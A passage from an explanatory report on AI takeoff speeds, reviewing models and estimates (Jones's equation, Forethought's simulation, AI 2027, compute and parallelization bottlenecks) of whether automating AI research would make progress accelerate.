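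The strengths of all the paths are then added together. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total exceeds 1. In their basic model there are two paths:

- Existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find the next improvement. In Jones's equation, this path has strength 1 − β.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If research labour grows in proportion to software, this path has strength λ.

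The total exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, so the condition r > 1 is a special case of the test.

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They look for the smallest gain in research productivity per point that would make progress self-sustaining. Their answer is about 15%, which follows from two estimates:

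1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A given percentage gain in efficiency has therefore needed about the same percentage increase in effort.
2. Across Epoch's data, a model gains about one point for every 15% increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more computing power.

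Together, these figures mean that gaining one point takes about 15% more research effort. If AI that scores one point higher is useful enough to supply that effort, the next point comes at least as quickly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly.

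They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The evidence at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's later system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that staff felt about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points.

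Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Under a standard economic formula, making that third four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The threshold is lower if algorithmic progress is faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They take their figure from a 2024 study of the initial training of language models, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers the whole development process and finds a tenfold gain each year. With that estimate and their other assumptions, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the current gain. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, which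 would raise the threshold again.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is best taken as weak evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the period they studied.

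The main calculation also leaves out the effect of better algorithms making AI more efficient to run, which gives a company more AI labour from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect in an appendix and show that it could push the total over the threshold when the main loop falls short. Tadepalli's model centres on the same kind of efficiency gain. The two papers measure different parts of the loop, so they disagree less than their headline results suggest.

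AI progress can pass the test for a while and later fail it. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls when the other process takes up nearly all the training time. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, a better version can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts."

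### Loops through chips and the wider economy

AI progress can still accelerate through other industries even if the software loop falls short of the threshold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others, as happens between software and chip design. These spillovers form one feedback loop. Money forms a second, because AI that raises economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

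In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This suggests that growth could take off while people still did most of the work in the economy.

The six-year figure comes from a model that assumes software research is already fully automated. It is not a forecast of when that will happen, or evidence that real output could become infinite. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The explosion therefore depends on the pace of automation, and 5% automation outside software research may be hard to reach in work that requires robots, laboratories or construction.

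Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give rough values of r for the separate loops and argue that these values can be added together. For chip technology, they start with historical data that imply an r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. Counting only the share of research that consists of human thinking lowers this to 3. They then double it, because better chips let developers both run more AI and train more capable AI. They reduce the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and note that some experts think current chip designs are close to fundamental limits.

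For chip production, they argue that twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, which already gives an r of about 1. Any improvement in robot technology would raise r further.

| Loops at work | Rough chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill base these chances on technology alone and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. If greater intelligence turned out to help research very little, all three loops would be weaker than expected.

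Feedback through hardware makes acceleration more likely, but the chip loops are slow, so the extra acceleration would unfold over years. This is true even if r for hardware is high, because r measures outputs relative to inputs, not how long each step takes. For a takeoff in days or weeks, almost all the acceleration would have to come from the software loop.

### How much AI research AI already does

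AI companies now publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. The fourfold gain in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview is one of the largest. Cunningham and colleagues collect several others:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared human and AI decisions about how to proceed with research, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had done so 50% of the time.
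- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

All three show rapid adoption, but none directly measures how much faster research goes. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures what the company puts into research. It still suggests that OpenAI finds AI valuable, since the company could have used the same computing power for experiments.

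Anthropic has also tried to measure automation across all its research. *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and outsiders cannot check the result because the company has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

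Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not imply a large speed-up. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people still lead.

Evidence from outside the AI companies is more mixed. A METR study found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. That result is now old, and the developers were working on existing projects, not doing AI research. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but these figures are still their own impressions.

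METR's most relevant test, from July 2026, compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence of exactly when more spending stops producing improvements.

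The pattern still matters for the feedback loop because if agents quickly exhaust the improvements they can find, running more of them adds little, and cheaper AI labour will not sustain acceleration. But a more capable agent might find improvements that today's agents miss, and the test does not measure how much each new generation adds.

Tests of individual research skills show similarly uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. One study found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another had AI attempt whole research projects and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

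The 15% threshold depends on how much extra research effort one more point of AI ability provides, and none of this evidence measures that. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which researchers work with more and less capable models. They also ask companies to publish how much they spend on running AI for research, compared with staff and experiments. They found almost no public data on that spending.

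## How many years of AI progress could fit into one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early estimate in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold improvement, into a year or less. Chips and algorithms together have recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year, so a 100,000-fold improvement equals about five years of overall AI progress.

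Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed model for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model starts when AI takes over all AI research at a company, and simulates what happens if the company's stock of chips then stays fixed. They define the starting point as when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900.

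The model measures AI progress in years at the recent pace, at which effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Forethought assumes that chips and software contributed equally to this progress. With chips fixed, software has to supply all the progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress.

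In this model, a doubling of software is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the initial training, then to three because a more capable AI is worth more than extra copies of the old one. At that rate, a year of AI progress is equivalent to eight doublings of software.

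### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI replaces the human researchers. It is far below 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and must share chips for experiments. Forethought collected several estimates.

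| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers guess the total | 10 times |
| The same researchers guess each source of the gain separately | 28 times |
| Researchers guess how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power | 21 times |
| A simple economic formula | 15 times |
| Analysis for the *AI 2027* scenario | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 times for a superhuman researcher |

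The formula treats how fast researchers think and how many there are separately. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, for a total speedup of about 15 times.

Forethought also cites a thought experiment from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which describes an AI company with fewer researchers and less time to think, but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects such a company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more. The two cases may also not be symmetric, because a company that loses researchers leaves its chips underused, while one that gains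 them leaves researchers waiting for chips.

Most of these estimates rest on a few people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. Forethought chose a median of 8, lower than nearly all the others, because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

Forethought's estimate of **the returns to research effort** starts from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought raises this to about 4 to include gains in ability, then lowers it to 1.2, mainly because the stock of chips stays fixed and research gets harder.

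**How far software can improve before it reaches its limits** is the least certain input. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28, making it 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. It widens this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times, then guesses how much more efficient than the human brain learning could become.

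| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
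| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The largest number comes from comparing the brain with language models. A rule of thumb for training them efficiently is to use about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, if it takes in one a second. A brain that could study for thousands of years might therefore learn far more. Forethought acknowledges that the best ratio for a brain could be quite different.

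The gains multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought cuts the upper end to 10^10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives a total range of 10^6 to 10^16, or six to sixteen years of AI progress.

**The gain from parallel labour** affects how quickly the pace changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Forethought's median estimate is 0.3, which means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. It gets 0.3 by multiplying a λ of 0.6, which allows for duplicated work, by 0.5, the share of software progress it attributes to thinking rather than computing power for experiments.

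### One run of the simulation

The simulation repeats a short loop:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of three months by the initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling.
2. Double the software and move the clock forward by that length.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). This makes the next doubling shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.
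5. Return to step 2.

The example below is an independent calculation, not one of Forethought's published runs. It uses the median values for the speed-up, r and p, and assumes the limit is a round sixty doublings away, so each doubling lowers r by 0.02.

| Doubling | r at the start | Length | Time since automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 5th | 1.12 | 10.1 days | 54 days |
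| 11th | 1.00 | 9.3 days | 111 days |
| 20th | 0.82 | 11.1 days | 200 days |
| 30th | 0.62 | 24 days | 1 year |

With median inputs, the pace rises by about a fifth and then falls, giving 30 doublings in the first year, or a little under four years of AI progress. An eightfold speed-up with no later change in pace would have produced 32 doublings, so almost all of the first year's progress comes from the initial speed-up. The feedback loop makes a large difference only when r starts well above 1.

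### The results

Forethought ran the simulation many times with random inputs from the ranges above. For the distance to the limits, every value in the range was equally likely. For the other three inputs, each doubling of the value was equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 had the same chance as one between 16 and 32.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
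| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and warns that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted." It is more confident that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times the recent pace and might be more than ten times. It does not expect thirty times the recent pace without a major change in how AI works, because that would need a 10^30-fold improvement in software.

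Simple arithmetic explains why the two probabilities are so different. If the pace stays constant after automation, three years of progress in one requires an initial speed-up of at least six, and about 60% of the assumed range is above that. Ten years in one is much harder because the limits have to be more than ten years away (a 60% chance) and r has to start above 1 (a 58% chance). Both happen in about 35% of runs, but many of those still fall short because r starts only slightly above 1 or progress slows too much as software approaches the limit.

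These results leave out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress. They also leave out pauses for people to check safety, understand what the AI has done or assess legal risks. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. It does not model new kinds of AI that could break the trend, or the possibility that current methods stop working soon after automation.

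One variant of the model adds the time needed to train new AI systems from scratch. As progress speeds up, the company has to use some of its software improvements to shorten training instead of making AI more capable, but this barely changes the results. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%, nearly double the original probability. Forethought still considers this consistent with its main conclusion.

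The increase comes from changes in the inputs. This variant starts earlier, when more easy progress is left, so Forethought raises the median r to 1.7 and puts the limits three years further away. Davidson has said that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff if the inputs are unchanged. The ten-year result therefore depends heavily on how much easy progress remains at the start.

### Whether the inputs are too uncertain

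In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one commenter objected that the model is far more detailed than its inputs justify. For example, Forethought assumes that a learning algorithm better than the brain's could bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The commenter asked why the gain could not be 300-fold, or three-million-fold, and worried that casual readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

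Davidson replied that the simulation takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. He had interviewed people about possible improvements beyond the brain and had others review the numbers. He agreed this part was especially speculative and that a much wider range for the limits would be reasonable, but he still thought the estimates contained some information. Ten years of progress would need a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved, and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.

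Another commenter pointed out that Davidson had added up the possible gains incorrectly, giving an upper end of 10^12 instead of 10^14. They also doubted that 10^14 was extreme, since transistor costs fell by a factor of about 10^8 between 1969 and 2005. Davidson corrected the sum and reran the model with the upper limit beyond human learning raised from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, so the three-year result is much less sensitive to guesses about ultimate limits.

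Another objection is that counting better AI as extra copies could miss the most important gains, because the best AI researchers might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could produce. To account for this, Davidson estimated how many extra researchers a small gain in ability is worth, and assumed that later gains bring the same percentage increase in speed. His inputs imply that research goes four times as fast when effective training compute grows tenfold. Using other estimates, he calculated a speedup of only 2.2 times, and said he might have given ability too much weight. Nobody has data on researchers far above the human range, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

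Commenters also pointed out that part of recent progress came from training on text that people had already written. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Automated researchers can't find another supply of text as large as the internet, so AI systems would have to create their own training material. He suggested that this might work better for practical skills, which internet text teaches poorly. The objection also casts doubt on the three-year result, which assumes that software can keep improving at something like its recent rate.

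### What days or weeks would need

The shortest period in Forethought's results is four months, but its formula can also be used to calculate what a shorter takeoff would require. Forethought did not do the calculations here.

If r stays constant and doubling research labour doubles the speed of progress, getting from monthly to daily doublings takes about 29 doublings at r = 1.2, or roughly a billionfold improvement. At r = 2, it takes about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. The assumption about labour corresponds to p = 1 in Forethought's formula, well above Forethought's highest value of 0.6.

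The median ceiling in Forethought's model is a hundred-billion-fold improvement, or about 37 doublings, which would be enough for both if r stayed constant. But r falls as software approaches the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance, and the doubling time never gets much shorter than twenty days, which is too slow for a takeoff in days by this route. If it starts at 2, software still reaches daily doublings, after about 13 doublings instead of ten.

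Forethought's own estimate of p makes daily doublings harder to reach. If p is 0.3 and r stays constant, software has to double about 98 times to go from doubling monthly to doubling daily at r = 1.2, and about 33 times at r = 2. The initial speed-up helps, since software would start out doubling every 11.4 days at the median speed-up and every 2.9 days at the highest.

Even so, three years of AI progress, or 24 doublings, would take about eleven days if the initial speed-up, r and p were all at the top of their ranges. With the median initial speed-up, and r and p still at the top, it would take about six weeks. A takeoff of a few weeks is therefore just possible within Forethought's ranges, but only if nearly every input is extremely favourable. A takeoff of a few days would need something outside those ranges, such as a discovery that suddenly makes AI far more capable.

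### A large speed-up without acceleration

Progress can also become much faster without continuing to accelerate. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt and estimates how large the speed-up is when r is below 1. Unlike the main simulation, the calculator assumes computing power keeps growing exponentially after automation.

Research labour then grows faster than it did when the company had to hire people, which speeds up progress. The company can add automated researchers as fast as it gets chips, and larger training runs make each one more productive. Progress also speeds up because better software produces more research labour, which improves software again. When r is below 1, each round of this feedback adds less than the one before, so the total gain is finite and proportional to 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, for example, the feedback doubles the pace.

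Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, overall AI progress would become 2.1 times as fast.

With fixed chips, the gain depends mostly on the initial speed-up. With a constant r of 0.7 and a p of 0.3, Forethought's formula gives nearly two years of AI progress in the first year after an eightfold speed-up, and about 3.6 years of progress in the first year after a 32-fold speed-up. In both cases, progress slows throughout the year.

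### AI 2027 and its successor

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which an AI company automates its research and reaches superintelligence within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the estimates behind the scenario. It splits takeoff into stages and estimates how long human researchers would need for each one without help from AI or more computing power. It then divides this time by how much AI would speed up the work.

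| Milestone | Speed of software research, compared with humans alone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of no time, otherwise 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

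A superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose experiments and interpret results as well as the best human. The next milestone is an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings of skill. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

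In the first stage, research speeds up from five to 25 times its normal pace, so four years of human work takes about four months. In the second stage, 19 years of human work takes about the same time because research is by then 25 to 250 times as fast as normal. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

These medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the last stage runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They estimated 0.3 years for the first stage, while four forecasters they consulted gave a combined estimate of 0.55. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Forethought's rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and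 Lifland's median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since helped build a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It focuses on *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, AI first automates all coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model also includes growth in computing power, which the earlier forecast and Forethought's simulation left out.

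Its developers ask whether better research taste could speed up progress without further gains from chips or coding. They call this a "taste-only singularity," which happens if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate how fast taste might improve, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. This evidence is indirect, since the ability to choose good experiments may not improve in the same way as those other skills.

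In *AI 2027*'s forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff can still be fast in the other simulations because computing power grows and better coding helps somewhat. The AI Futures Project also estimates a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median.

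Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his overall judgement, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. His probabilities cover a different interval from Forethought's, because he counts from full coding automation and Forethought counts from when AI can do all of AI research.

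The new model also puts the start of takeoff later. With median inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in one version of the earlier timelines model. About two of the five years' difference arise because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. The earlier model didn't properly account for improvements becoming harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the help from intermediate AI systems. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected its published comparison of the two models. The correction moved the new model's forecast for a superhuman coder later and made takeoff slightly slower.

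The later start doesn't directly imply a slower takeoff, but in the model the two tend to go together, because inputs that bring automation sooner also tend to speed up the progress that follows. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo is unsure that a later start really goes with a slower takeoff. He suggests that if automation arrives late, companies may have so much computing power by then that takeoff becomes extremely fast.

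METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model for depending so strongly on the trend in METR's time horizon. One input sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this input, and that directly measuring how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range considerably.

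Such measurements would help to date the start of takeoff, but forecasts of its speed also depend on how researchers model the process. Kokotajlo says he trusts the new model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines. For now, he expects disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more than better estimates of individual inputs. Forethought models better AI as extra parallel workers, but the AI Futures Project objects to this and considers research taste a more natural measure. Forethought's median r is slightly above 1, while the AI Futures Project's median case has no taste-only singularity. Both give substantial probability to faster and slower outcomes.

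## Whether experiments, chips and sequential work slow the loop

The software loop speeds up only if more AI researchers produce more progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model in which progress depends only on thinking leaves out experiments and so overstates growth, while one that assumes a fixed number of chips understates it. Experiments may slow the loop, and so may training time, researchers getting in one another's way, and AI improving only at tasks that are easy to score.

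### Chips for experiments

AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. How well one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of chips to staff. Economists often combine the two inputs like this:

Research effort = [γ × chips^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × thinking^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

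Here γ (gamma) is the weight on chips, and both inputs start at 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. With chips fixed, research effort can never exceed γ^(−σ/(1−σ)). With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the original effort at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
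|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to both σ and γ. It is 512 at σ = 0.9. If chips have a weight of only a quarter, the ceiling is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 256 at σ = 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the software loop when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed chips, so it should still be compared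 with 1.

Both high and low values of σ are plausible. Researchers with more time to think can design experiments better, choose more promising ones and learn more from small tests. But someone eventually has to test the ideas, and some tests need a lot of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced staff against research chips between 2014 and 2024. When they measured chips by raw computing power, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that more researchers can readily make up for fewer chips. When they instead measured chips by the number of experiments each company could run at close to the size of its latest models, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra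 experiments.

The two estimates conflict because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that staff took a smaller share of spending, which suggests that companies were replacing staff with chips. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they probably can't do without them.

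The data on research chips are weak. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That would be a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may define training differently. The size of the true ratio would not affect σ if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, either estimate could be wrong.

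Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results, including one that used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 implies a ceiling and 2.58 does not. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would be roughly 300 times the original research effort, too high to matter much at first. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

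Davidson replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a discovery halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher and each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many of both. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

This works only if the efficiency of experiments rises fast enough. Suppose experiments become only 1.4 times as efficient each time thinking becomes twice as efficient. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and r has to exceed 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites figures that suggest a gap of about this size. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, while the computing power needed to train one halved about every eight months. But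 running costs also fell because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and Forethought settles on about six months for both.

Davidson's reply is weaker if experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model. Better algorithms would then make both the best model and the experiments more powerful, but the company couldn't run more experiments. It could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same level of capability, so that experiments at that level needed less compute as algorithms improved. But discoveries made this way would also have to work in more powerful models later.

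Small experiments would help if their results reliably carried over to large models. A company that could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on scale, which suggests this would be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they match the available training compute, and then AI ability stops improving until the company gets more chips.

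### Dividing the work

Jones's equation already allows for duplicated work, but the penalty is the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and enough of them could make it arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

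Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents, do something similar for software. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. After AI automates research, there are three possible outcomes:

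- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

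Under Jones's equation, once the limit on useful researchers takes effect, progress accelerates only if coordination improves enough. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software has to let about 1.8 times as many researchers work usefully at once. If r is 2, about 1.4 times as many is enough. If r is only slightly above 1, coordination therefore has to improve almost as fast as the number of AI researchers grows.

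The limit might take effect gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could divide up the easiest tasks first, so each further increase in numbers would help less.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

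A company could also use its chips to make each AI researcher better or faster instead of running more of them. In Forethought's formula, 900 times as much thinking makes progress 30 times as fast if all of it comes from faster researchers, but only about 8 times as fast if all of it comes from more researchers. Trammell accepts that AI researchers could improve in quality much faster than people do. His argument is therefore strongest against models that treat every improvement in AI as extra workers, as Forethought's does.

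Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up, and that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit, but he says hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. METR's earlier NanoGPT test doesn't settle the question, because its agents may have stopped finding improvements for reasons unrelated to coordination.

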